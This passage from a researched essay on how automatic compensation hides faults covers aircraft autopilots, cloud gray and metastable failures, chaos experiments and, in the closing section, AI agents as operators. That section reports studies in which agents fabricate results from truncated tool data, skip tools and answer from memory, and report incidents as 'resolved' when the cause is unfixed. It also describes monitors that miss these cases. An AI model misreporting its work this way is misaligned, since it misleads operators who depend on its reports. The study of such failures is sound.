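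KNKT concluded that the pilots might have misread the evidence that the autopilot was compensating, though it did not list masking by the autopilot among the contributing factors. The pilots expected a right turn, and the wheel was turned to the right. In a normal turn, the wheel returns to neutral once the aircraft has banked, so a wheel that stayed turned should have alerted them. When the bank warning sounded, the aircraft was banked 37 degrees to the left. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, which removed its correction, and turned the wheel from right to left, where it stayed for four seconds. He may have believed the aircraft was banking too far to the right.

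Crews had already reported 65 autothrottle problems since 2013. Engineers most often responded by cleaning electrical connectors, and they stopped looking once the system's self-test showed no fault. The same pilot had recovered from a similar event in March 2020, but nobody reported it to the company or entered it in the maintenance log.

### Pilot against autopilot at Nagoya

In the crash of China Airlines 140 at Nagoya on 26 April 1994, the autopilot itself caused the disturbance. According to Gawron, the crew of the Airbus A300 accidentally selected go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing, while trying to land. They pushed the nose down to stay on the approach path. When they engaged the autopilot, it was still in go-around mode and trimmed the nose up.

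The crew and the autopilot were working at cross-purposes, as defined earlier for organisations. The crew were trying to land while the autopilot was set to climb, and their opposing corrections left the aircraft badly out of trim. When the crew then tried to climb away, that trim, high thrust and flaps retracted too far together led to a fatal stall. A similar conflict on an Interflug Airbus A310 in Moscow in 1991 caused extreme swings in pitch before the crew recovered.

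More autopilot authority might have helped China Airlines 006, at least for a while, but at Nagoya it would have given the autopilot more power to counteract the pilots' inputs. The Nagoya crew needed to know what the autopilot was set to do.

### Control rooms and worn equipment

A process plant may have far more control loops than an aircraft, and its equipment can wear out over months. Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about industrial process control, warned that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control. The operator then has to take over when conditions are most difficult. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's more general point that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

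Operators may also lose information that no instrument measured. Norman cites Shoshana Zuboff's description of a modern paper mill, where workers who had once walked the floor, hearing, smelling and feeling the process, now sat above it in a soundproof glass control room. A worker on the floor might have heard a pump straining while the control room display still showed the tank level on target.

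The air-handling studies by Kelly and Bushby and by Castro and colleagues, described earlier, show that a control loop can hide a fault. But they concern building ventilation, and the researchers introduced the faults themselves, so they don't show how often hidden faults contribute to accidents in refineries or chemical plants.

The time available for a handover depends heavily on which quantity triggers the alarm. Suppose liquid flows into a tank at 70 litres a minute, and a controller sets the speed of the pump that removes it. A new pump can remove 100 litres a minute, but wear reduces its capacity by 1 litre a minute each week. The pump reaches 90% speed after about 22 weeks and full speed after 30. An alert at 90% speed therefore gives the plant about eight weeks to repair the pump.

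An alarm on the tank level, set 500 litres below the brim, cannot sound until the inflow has exceeded what the pump can remove. In week 31 the inflow exceeds the pump's capacity by 1 litre a minute, so the operators have about eight hours after the alarm before the tank overflows. If the inflow had jumped to 90 litres a minute in week 28, they would have had 28 minutes.

### Does automation still prevent more accidents than it causes?

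Norman accepts that automation probably makes flying safer. He wrote in 1989 that accident rates had fallen as airlines introduced automation, and that people usually credited automation for the fall. That is a correlation, and training, engines and air traffic control were also changing over the same years. But the case for automation is still strong, because accident reports don't count the flights on which an autopilot corrected for a disturbance and nothing happened. Manual flying also demands constant attention, which people cannot always give.

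Saturation also seems to be a small part of the problem with cockpit automation. Gawron lists 26 accidents and incidents between 1972 and 2013, and describes the autopilot as masking an approaching loss of control in only one, China Airlines 006. Many of the others involve wrong settings or unexpected modes. The list isn't a random sample, so it can't give a reliable rate, but it doesn't support treating masking as the main danger.

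An airline can keep using the autopilot and still show pilots how much it is compensating. Norman later wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors learn to expect it to work. On that view, a good safety record makes feedback more important, because people have fewer reasons to check the automation.

### Displays, alerts and gradual handover

The simplest remedy is to display the automation's effort. This can work. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated a case in which an offset handwheel on a Dash 8 turned out to be the result of a broken aileron cable. But the wheel was also visible on China Airlines 006 and in the fuel-leak case. When Norman joined an informal simulator replay of the leak, the second officer missed the wheel's position despite having read the original incident report.

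A useful display would therefore need to show the autopilot's effort where pilots already look and compare it with the autopilot's limit. "87% of autopilot roll control in use" is easier to interpret than a wheel turned by 20 degrees. Sriwijaya 182 shows that the display should also compare the effort with what the manoeuvre normally requires. A wheel turned 19 degrees to the right looks reasonable in a right turn unless the pilot knows that it should be near neutral by that point in the turn.

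*Alerting before saturation* does not depend on anyone watching. On China Airlines 006, an alert at 80% of the limit would have sounded by 10:13:10, at least 33 seconds before saturation. An alert at 30% would have sounded about 40 seconds earlier, but gusts and ordinary manoeuvres would probably set it off much more often. Norman warned in 1989 that alarms with a single threshold were already too numerous and unreliable. He thought that any competent programmer could add a warning for a known problem, such as growing wheel deflection, but that nobody yet knew how to make a system recognise unfamiliar ones.

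An alert also has to measure the effort correctly, which the Sriwijaya monitor may not have done. Nor does an alert identify the cause. In 2015, the pilots of a Saab 2000 near Manchester noticed an unusual attitude and then received a roll mistrim alert, which warns of unbalanced forces in the aileron system. According to the AAIB, they disconnected the autopilot and returned to level flight. A display then indicated that both ailerons were deflected upwards. According to the AAIB's full report, the pilots relied on the display without looking at the ailerons through the window. They followed a checklist for an aileron failure, although it did not seem to fit the symptoms. As the checklist required, they separated the left and right controls, which made the aircraft harder to handle, but they landed safely.

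With *gradual handover*, the correction stays in place while control passes to a person. Boeing's 747 training manual already described a version done by hand. After an engine failure, the pilot adds thrust, trims the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centred, and only then disconnects the autopilot while holding the controls firmly. In the example with 10 units of rolling force, rudder trim takes over almost all of the autopilot's 9 units before the pilot disconnects it, so disconnecting changes little.

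This procedure takes time, and the crew must know that they need it, so it works best with an early alert. Designers could instead let the autopilot use the rudder, which would give it much more reserve after an engine failure. But the control wheel would stay close to centre, and the pilots would lose the one sign the crew of China Airlines 006 had of how much the autopilot was correcting, so the rudder trim would need its own display.

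## Cloud services, partial failures and what chaos experiments miss

An autopilot's control wheel turns as its corrections grow. A cloud service runs thousands of small compensators, such as retries, load balancers and automatic restarts, but few of them show their corrections as visibly. The service also has many customers, so it can fail completely for some of them while its overall metrics barely change.

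### Gray failure

Ryan Huang and colleagues introduced the term *gray failure* in 2017 for a component that appears to work but is broken for some of the programs that use it. As *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) summarises the idea, the mark of a gray failure is *differential observability*, a mismatch between what an application sees and what the failure detector sees. Huang and Li (2024), in *Gray Failure*, set out four combinations:

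| | Detector reports health | Detector reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Every application works | Healthy, or a fault that is still dormant | Fault tolerance is covering for a fault |
| At least one application suffers | Gray failure | Crash |

One incident can move around this grid. According to AWS's *Gray failures*, it may start as a gray failure, become a detected one, be hidden by fault tolerance, and then turn gray again because nobody has addressed the cause. The grid doesn't show how much reserve a service has left, so a service close to its limit belongs in the same cell as one with plenty to spare, as long as every application still gets responses.

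*Deepview*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, describes a gray failure at Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure rents out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share physical servers. Their disks are in separate storage clusters, which the machines reach over a network. If a disk doesn't respond for two minutes, Azure's software deliberately crashes the virtual machine to protect its data.

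Engineers brought a new Azure storage cluster online with a wrong setting, which switched on a test feature in the cache. The feature wrongly marked some disks as deleted, and the virtual machines that needed them crashed. Customers who relied on those disks had no service, while the cluster went on serving its other disks. Only about ten virtual machines an hour failed at first, and never more than 28, in a cloud where thousands go down every day for many reasons. Azure's earlier alarm, which relied on a fixed threshold, would have caught the problem 22 hours later than Deepview, a tool that compares the storage and computing clusters used by failed machines to find what they have in common.

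Over one month, Deepview flagged 100 patterns of failure at Azure. Seventy matched existing incident tickets, and the other 30 were real faults that previous alerts had missed. These counts come from the tool's own developers, but even a much smaller share of missed faults would mean that detectors regularly showed the system as healthy while some customers' machines crashed.

The misconfigured cluster was hidden by the totals, not by a compensator. In another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a compensator caused the damage. During maintenance on a high-level network switch, some of the switches below it mistakenly detected errors on their links to it. An automatic service responded by shutting down most of those links, and a safety mechanism kept the last three open. Storage traffic then surged, the three links became congested, and up to 5% of the virtual machines on the affected paths crashed.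 Shutting down a link makes sense when it is faulty and the others have room for its traffic, but these links were sound and the three left open soon had no room.

Failure detectors often miss these problems because their checks are easier to pass than the work users need done. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in ZooKeeper, a service that helps programs on many machines coordinate. Clients could no longer write any data, yet the lead server kept exchanging heartbeats, the regular messages that show a server is alive. A brief network problem had blocked the part of the program that handled writes, but the heartbeats continued because a different part sent them. A server in this condition still answered "imok" to a direct query about its health.

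The programs that depended on ZooKeeper did encounter errors, but programs usually handle an error by retrying, resetting themselves or falling back on a stored result, and they rarely report it elsewhere. At best they write it to their own logs, which engineers read when they are already troubleshooting. The compensation therefore hides both the fault and the evidence of it. *Orchestrating Cross Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* (2025) reports that gray failures are still constant in production clouds and that engineers still deal with most of them by hand.

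### What averages hide

AWS gives an example of how an average can hide one application's slowdown. Three applications share a system, and their average latencies are 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds (ms). The system's average is therefore 53 ms, and its alarm goes off at 60 ms. If the first application's latency rises by 40%, to 70 ms, the system's average reaches only 59.7 ms and the alarm doesn't go off.

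The average hides larger individual slowdowns as the number of customers grows. With three equal customers, one has to slow down by 21 ms to raise the average by the 7 ms needed to trigger the alarm. With 1,000, one could slow down by almost seven seconds without triggering it.

Averages can also look good when most users are suffering. *The Tail at Scale*, an article about Google's services, considers a server that normally answers in 10 ms but takes a full second for one request in 100. If we assume that the other 99 all take 10 ms, the server's average is about 20 ms. Now suppose that each user request needs answers from 100 such servers and has to wait for the slowest. It is fast only if all 100 are fast:

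0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So about 63% of user requests take a second or more. The figure is the same if 1% of the servers in a very large fleet are always slow and each request goes to 100 servers chosen at random. But every request is slow if the fleet has exactly 100 servers, one of them is always slow, and each request needs all of them. Even if only one server response in 10,000 is slow, almost one in five user requests is slow when each needs 2,000 servers.

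Google's engineers compensate with *hedged requests*. If a reply doesn't arrive after a brief wait, the caller sends the same request to another copy of the data and uses whichever reply comes first. In one benchmark, the caller read 1,000 values from 100 servers and sent a second request after 10 ms. The 99.9th-percentile time to read all 1,000 values fell from 1,800 ms to 74 ms, and the servers received just 2% more requests.

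Sending a second request to another copy when the first is slow adds little load, but it works only when the slowness doesn't affect several copies at once. If the caller sends the second request after a delay that 5% of requests normally exceed, the extra load is about 5%. If the whole cluster slows down until every request exceeds that delay, every request goes out twice, which doubles the load on servers that are already slow.

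Google's search systems can also stay fast by answering before the slowest servers have replied. This keeps response time steady but leaves the results slightly incomplete. Google takes care to keep such answers rare, but a graph of response times would not reveal it if they became common.

### Retry arithmetic

Retries are probably the simplest compensator in a cloud service. Suppose a program sends a request to a backend, such as a database, and tries again up to twice if it fails. Let p be the chance that an attempt fails, and assume for now that each attempt fails independently of the others. The user sees a failure only if all three attempts fail:

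user failures = p³

The program always makes the first attempt, makes the second only if the first fails, and makes the third only if both have failed:

attempts per request = 1 + p + p²

| Attempts that fail | User failures without retries | User failures with retries | Extra load on the backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.8% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 75% |
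| 100% | 100% | 100% | 200% |

A backend that fails one attempt in five is in serious trouble, but with retries, more than 99% of users' requests still succeed. The retries also increase traffic by 24%, which is a much clearer sign of trouble than the few failed requests, but a busy day could cause the same increase. To tell the difference, the team that runs the backend needs to know how many of the attempts are retries.

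Retries are less effective when a request's attempts tend to fail together than when they fail independently. Suppose that one request in five needs a record on a dead disk, and the rest always succeed. All three attempts at each of those requests fail, so users see 20% failures instead of 0.8%, and the backend receives 40% more load instead of 24%. In both cases 20% of first attempts fail, so a test that randomly fails 20% of attempts is a poor way to predict the effects of a dead disk.

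Retries are most harmful when attempts fail because the backend is overloaded. Each retry then adds load, which raises p and leads to more retries. The effect multiplies across layers of programs. If three programs in a chain each make up to three attempts, one user click can produce 27 attempts at the last backend.

### Metastable failure

Overload of this kind can continue after its original cause is gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A *trigger*, such as a short network fault, pushes a system into a bad state, and a *sustaining loop* keeps it there after the trigger ends.

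In their database example, as The Coder Cafe's *Metastable failures* explains it, the database can handle 300 queries a second. Retries can double the load, however, so the safe threshold is only 150. The system has three possible states:

- *Stable*: below 150 queries a second, the database recovers by itself from any temporary overload.
- *Vulnerable*: between 150 and 300, it works normally until a large enough trigger comes along.
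- *Failed*: the retries keep it overloaded, even though users are sending no more queries than before.

Suppose users send 200 queries a second, and a network fault briefly cuts off the database. The queries time out, and the callers send each one again. The database now receives 400 queries a second but can complete only 300, so the backlog grows by 100 every second. Soon its answers arrive after the callers have stopped waiting, and the callers retry those queries too. The load stays at 400 even though the network is working again. If users had been sending 140 queries a second, the retries would have raised the load to 280 at most, and the database would have caught up.

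Before the fault, the database is already running 50 queries a second above its safe threshold. An operator who calculates reserve as capacity minus traffic would miss this and find 100 queries a second to spare. The operator couldn't detect the problem from the error rate either, because it is equally low at 140 and 200 queries a second.

Ordinary metrics can improve even when a change makes the system worse. Brooker warns in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* that engineers who look only at the daily error rate may conclude that more retries are better. In the example, if 1% of attempts fail on a normal day, allowing a second retry cuts the failures that users see from 0.01% to 0.0001%. But each query can then arrive three times, which lowers the safe threshold from 150 to 100.

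The metrics may still mislead once the system has failed. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes, from *goodput*, the amount of useful work it completes. The overloaded database completes 300 queries a second, the most it has ever done, but almost nobody is still waiting for the answers. Brooker also thinks that Bronson and colleagues overstate how new the idea of such failures is, because control engineering and health care have long known about them. The tap changers that stepped past their best setting, and lowered the voltage they were meant to raise, failed in a similar way.

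Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can serve 300 requests a second. With a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handling 90% of requests, the pair can serve 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. Staying stable would mean paying for ten times the database capacity and rarely using the extra. Charapko's *It Is OK to Be Metastable* argues that running in the vulnerable state is acceptable if engineers understand the workload, design for common triggers and protect the weakest components. That is reasonable, but it depends on knowing how vulnerable the system is. *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, which Charapko co-wrote, calls this knowledge usually "a best guess". *Analyzing Metastable Failures*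 (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) offers models that predict when a service is vulnerable.

### How common metastable failures are

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, less than 4% of the reports. They added one more from inside Twitter. Though rare in the reports, these failures tend to be severe. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

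About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or dormant bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In more than 55% of cases, engineers recovered by cutting the load directly, for example by rejecting requests.

These shares are less certain than they look. The researchers searched for signs such as retries, growing queues and load cutting, so the cases they found were likely to have those features. Many reports lacked detail, and the researchers marked several incidents as only plausibly metastable. The AWS figure is the most informative because it starts from a list of serious outages, but it covers only 15 events at one company.

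The survey also broadened the 2021 account. A trigger can lower a system's capacity instead of raising its load, as when engineers deploy inefficient code. The sustaining loop can also lower capacity. At Twitter, overload made programs spend more time on garbage collection, which reclaims unused memory, leaving less time for requests. Vulnerability also comes in degrees, because a system that survives a small or brief trigger may not survive a larger or longer one.

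In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (June 2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues objected that this approach defines the problem by its symptoms, chiefly high latency and low goodput. They look for the cause in a *metastable fault*, which is a cycle of components that would each settle down on their own, but whose adjustments disturb one another. This closely resembles the case of the crews who turned their hoses on the same fire from opposite sides.

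The main example is a simulated server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Callers resend any unanswered request every four steps, so 20 overdue requests add five retries per step and use up the spare capacity. The server recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one it spends so much time on repeats of requests it has already answered that new requests go unanswered and produce more repeats.

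The usual remedy is to turn users away until the queue clears. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the order in which the server handles requests matters more. In their analysis, the failure disappears if callers wait longer after each failed attempt. A better fix, which avoids the added wait, is for the server to put retries in a separate queue and process original requests first. Neither change requires more capacity.

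Farahbakhsh and colleagues also report a metastable failure that did not show up as overload. At a large gaming platform, the software that was supposed to keep a fixed number of servers running got into a loop, and the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. An alarm on latency or goodput might miss this kind of failure. If such cases are common, the 2022 survey undercounts metastable failures, because it was based on a search for signs of overload. But Farahbakhsh and colleagues present only three case studies, and two of them involve the familiar retry and cache problems. Their definition is the better guide to a repair, but they haven't yet shown how many failures the older definition misses.

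### The AWS outage of October 2025

A large AWS outage in October 2025 included one clear case of a failure that lasted longer than its trigger. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in the company's Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, failed first. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

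One AWS program regularly drew up plans that listed DynamoDB's current addresses. Three independent copies of a second program put the plans into effect, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. That night, the copies interfered with each other:

1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusual delays and kept retrying.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
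3. The delayed copy, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other copy deleted that old plan as part of its clean-up, and DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address.

The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand. They finished at 2:25 a.m., and within 15 minutes customers could reach the database again.

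Customers still couldn't start new virtual machines. An AWS manager program holds a *lease* on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes using DynamoDB. While that database was unreachable, the leases gradually expired, which shrank the pool of servers on which AWS could start new machines. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, so a count of them would not have revealed the problem.

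At 2:25 the manager began renewing all the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before the manager could finish them, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The company had no established procedure for it, and several attempted fixes failed. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

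This fits the definition of a metastable failure, although AWS doesn't call it one. The trigger had been over for almost two hours when engineers found a remedy that worked, which was to reduce the load. The rest of the outage, which lasted about fourteen and a half hours in total, fits the definition less well. From 5:28, a second program had to send network settings to all the new machines, and its backlog, an ordinary deferred disturbance, took until 10:36 to clear.

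AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, are a doubtful case. Their health checks kept testing new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. The machines failed one check and passed the next, so the system kept removing them and putting them back. The constant changes overloaded the health checks, and the delays set off an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 engineers switched off the failover, a compensating mechanism, which brought healthy machines back into use, and the connection errors stopped. The failures formed a loop, but the late network settings that triggered it lasted for another hour, so nobody can say whether the loop would have continued without them.

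### What a chaos experiment counts as a pass

Chaos engineering means deliberately causing faults in a running service to find weaknesses before they lead to an accident. The engineers first choose a measurable output that indicates normal service, such as the share of requests that succeed. Netflix, where the practice began, used the number of videos that customers start per second. The *steady-state hypothesis* is that this output will stay in its normal range during the fault. The engineers then inject the fault, often for a small share of traffic, and compare the results with traffic they left alone. The service passes unless the output moves, which reveals a weakness.

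The rule is reasonable because users care about whether the service works, not how busy a database is, and fault tolerance exists to keep their experience steady. But it also means that an experiment passes if the controlled variable stays steady. A pass shows that the reserve was large enough for that fault, on that day and at that level of traffic, but gives little information about how much reserve remains.

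The database can handle 300 queries a second, and its callers retry up to twice. Suppose engineers make 20% of attempts fail at random and require at least 99% of users' requests to succeed. According to the retry formula, 99.2% do. If users send 200 queries a second, the database receives 248 during the experiment, 52 below its capacity. If they send 240, it receives about 298, only 2 below capacity. Both experiments pass with the same score. If users sent 250, the load would exceed capacity, and the experiment could start a real retry storm.

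In that example, the failed attempts reach the database, but many fault-injection tools intercept a call and return an error before it leaves the calling program. With such a tool, 20% of the 248 attempts per second in the first experiment would never reach the database. It would receive about 198, slightly fewer than on a normal day, so an engineer watching both the database and the users would find no strain.

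Precautions that make experiments safe can also hide the strain. If the engineers inject the fault into only 1% of traffic, retries raise the load on the database by 0.24%, which nobody would notice. The database has spare capacity for these retries because the fault doesn't affect the other 99% of traffic. Limiting the fault this way is right when real customers are involved, but a small experiment can't show whether the database would survive the same fault in all traffic at once.

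The lease failure at AWS suggests that a system can also pass a chaos experiment too easily if the fault is short or the test uses a small copy of the system. The leases expired over more than two and a half hours, so a ten-minute DynamoDB outage might have left most of them in place. To see why size matters, suppose a manager can renew 100 leases a minute and abandons any attempt that takes longer than ten minutes. It can renew 800 expired leases in eight minutes, but with 5,000 waiting, most attempts would time out before their turn, and the manager could waste much of its time on them. AWS says its own manager got stuck because of the large number of servers, and The Coder Cafe likewise notes that small-scale tests don't reveal the loops behind metastable failures.

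An experiment that ends when the engineers remove the fault would miss the problem altogether, since the manager collapsed only after DynamoDB came back.

### Experiments that measured more than the headline

Some published experiments have measured a system's internal state along with its output, and the two can lead to different conclusions. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' simulation, the surge that the server survived briefly raised goodput, because the server used its spare capacity to answer more requests than usual. The number of requests waiting for an answer also rose for a time, but an evaluator who measured only goodput would have seen an improvement.

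The 2018 study that described the ZooKeeper case reproduced 15 gray failures from production systems in real software and compared ways of detecting them. Existing detectors caught only one within 300 seconds. The study then changed the programs so that each one also reported the errors it met when calling others, and this detected all 15 failures in less than seven seconds each. So in most of these failures, the signals that operators normally rely on stayed normal while neighbouring components were already meeting errors.

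Google's hedging benchmark measured the extra load from compensation directly, reporting 2% more requests along with the shorter wait. None of these examples is a chaos experiment on a live service with paying customers, so they show what evaluators can learn from component measurements, but not how often chaos experiments in industry omit those measurements.

Practitioners can fairly reply that a careful team doesn't rely on a single number. It also watches slow requests, queue lengths, processor load and retries, and stops the experiment if any of them gets too high. Huang and Li, one of whom works at Azure, similarly told reliability engineers that monitoring availability percentages and heartbeats is not enough, and recommended combining several kinds of signals with an approximation of what applications see. They also listed bringing this approach into testing as an open challenge, which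 suggests that it was not yet routine in 2024.

The reply answers much of the objection, provided that the extra measurements affect the verdict. A team may record the database's load and still report only that the service passed. Failing the service merely because the load rose would be wrong, since reserve capacity is meant to be used in a fault. The team could instead report how much capacity was left, because a pass with 2 queries a second to spare would lead to a different decision from a pass with 52.

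A team that measures only its own service will miss the load it puts on other services. It will also miss a failed recovery if it measures only during the fault. AWS already tested its systems at scale before October 2025. It has since said it is building additional tests for the step that failed, in which the manager re-establishes its leases after an outage.

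## AI agents as operators and the difference between a cleared alert and a repaired fault

An alert clears when the condition that set it off no longer holds, for example when the error rate falls back below 1%. Repairing a fault means removing its cause. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a payment service. A new release keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. As memory fills, the service spends more time reclaiming it, and payments slow down. The checkout program retries the slow payments, and the extra traffic raises latency until an alert goes off.

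An AI agent could clear the alert either by restarting the payment program or by rolling back to the previous release. Restarting may lower latency for a while, but it leaves the faulty release running. Rolling back removes the cause, but Zhao and colleagues count the recovery as complete only once the service meets its targets again and the queues behind it are back to an acceptable level.

### How an agent differs from a fixed controller

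A thermostat can only turn the boiler up or down, so the boiler's output measures all of its effort. An agent that operates a cloud service can restart programs, change settings, add machines, redirect traffic or edit code, and each of these actions shows up in a different metric.

Suppose the payment program uses 2 GB of memory after a restart, leaks 1 GB an hour, and has to restart when it reaches its limit of 8 GB. The leak is proportional to traffic. The agent could respond in several ways:

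| Response | Restarts per day | Memory set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the program whenever it is full | 4 | 8 GB |
| Raise the limit to 14 GB | 2 | 14 GB |
| Raise the limit, add a second copy and split the traffic | 2 | 28 GB |
| Roll back the release | 0 | 8 GB |

After the agent raised the memory limit, the service would leak memory as fast as before but restart half as often. An engineer who tracks only restarts might conclude that the service was getting healthier. Tracking memory use as well would reveal the workaround, but the agent could next send some of the traffic to another region, which neither measurement would show.

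The amount of work an agent does is another possible gauge. Companies pay for the text a model generates, so they already meter it, in units called tokens. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, simulated memory errors by flipping two bits in one of a model's weights. On a smart-home benchmark, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, while the number of output tokens rose by 51.3%. The agent seems to have done more work to compensate for the errors and keep its results steady.

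Across three benchmarks, 96% of the extra tokens came from malfunctioning runs, in which the model got stuck repeating a single token until it reached its limit. Some runs did recover. In the one benchmark where agents could act repeatedly, the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, went on to complete the task after about a quarter of its malformed tool calls. But the token count mainly reflected the repetition, so an evaluator would have been wrong to treat it as a measure of control effort.

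Unlike a thermostat, an agent also often writes the status report. This could be an advantage, because an agent can report that it has restarted the same program four times since midnight, much as Norman wanted an autopilot to speak up like a good first officer. But it can also write "resolved", and an engineer with many incidents to review may read only that word.

The agent usually works on top of other automation. In his 2025 presentation on AI agents, Woods treats operations as *joint activity*, in which people and several automated systems depend on one another's actions. He draws on a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, in which Rayo and colleagues found that one automated system can hide another's misbehaviour. They also found that a system compensating for another can bring the aircraft into an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from, as the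 two automatic systems did on Sriwijaya 182. Woods concludes that people need new kinds of information when they monitor automation that is itself monitoring other automation. These findings concern aircraft and apply to cloud agents only by analogy, but an agent that supervises automatic scaling and retries is in a similar position.

Published research contains little evidence about agents that act on production services. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could change the systems they operated. Neither of those two had been tested in a controlled comparison in production. The audit excluded claims that appear only in marketing, and Google and Microsoft both say their agents already resolve some incidents without human help. All the experiments below used test systems.

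### When the agent's tools return bad data

An agent observes a service only through tools such as database queries and log searches, so a faulty tool can mislead it much as a miscalibrated sensor misleads a thermostat. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents, running on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave the agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made a tool fail in one of nine ways. Kaynar and colleagues graded 2,100 final answers as correct, as an honest failure, or as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

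| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750. DeepSeek-V4, one of the stronger models, fabricated in 5.5% of runs overall but in 27.2% of runs with truncated data.

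Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts bad data when it first encounters it and then builds on it. Truncated or malformed data reached the agents in 609 runs. In 554 of these, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

The count of repeated calls measures acceptance only indirectly, because an agent that doesn't repeat a call may have noticed the problem and turned to another source. In 84 of the runs with the truncation fault, the fault also had no effect, because the tool's output contained nothing it could degrade. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence because it kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when they received an explicit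 refusal.

Oversight triggered by visible errors also misses faults that don't produce them. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combined a stronger model with automatic checks of the final answer, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall. With truncated data, it fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor started only after a visible error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 truncated-data runs. An instruction never to fabricate helped with visible errors but not with truncated data, presumably because the agents had not detected that anything was missing.

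Retries have a similar limit. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, replayed the same fault with and without a proposed fix. With automatic retries, an agent using Llama 3.3 70B handled 10 of 10 timeout scenarios correctly, up from 3. With stale data, the number went from 4 to 3, a difference too small to mean anything. A retry can get past a timeout, but retrying a stale source usually returns the same outdated value.

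In one stale-data scenario, the task was to give India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, labeled with its year. Three of five agent configurations presented it as current. The other two accounted for the date and gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. All five did worst on bad data that arrived without an error message. The best configuration, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 29 of 40 such scenarios, and the one using Llama passed 13.

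The successful retries also masked faults. In one timeout scenario, Llama reported that a scheduled job was valid even though the validation tool had never returned a result. With retries, the tool's wrapper repeated the call and returned the real result. The user got a correct answer, which is a clear improvement, but the wrapper did not pass the timeout on to the agent, so the agent could not have mentioned in its report that the tool was unreliable.

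An agent can also complete a task without the tool. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested agents built on two open models, gpt-oss 20B and 120B. When the researchers injected faults in proportions taken from problem reports on public tool servers, the average task completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. In one run, an agent that was supposed to use a unit converter did every conversion from memory. A language model that graded the run gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for appropriate use of tools.

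Iannillo and colleagues found this kind of bypass in 27 of 450 runs with faults, but also in 21 and 16 of 450 runs in two conditions without faults. Most bypassing was therefore a habit rather than a response to broken tools, and in 17 of the 27 runs the model made no tool call that a fault could have affected. Still, the run shows that an answer can score highly even when the model never used the tool. This may be harmless for unit conversions, but it would matter more for an operator, because no model can recall a service's current error rate.

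None of these studies tested agents on keeping a live service running, but an agent that closed an incident because it found no errors in a truncated log would be making the same mistake as the one that added up half the sales table.

### SREGym: fixing a fault without diagnosing it

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on live systems. The benchmark contains 90 problems, each with one or more faults in a small cloud application. The applications run on Kubernetes, software that starts, restarts and moves programs across a group of machines. The agent first submits a written diagnosis and then tries to *mitigate* the failure, which means restoring the system to health. Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times with Stratus, a research agent built for operations, and with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

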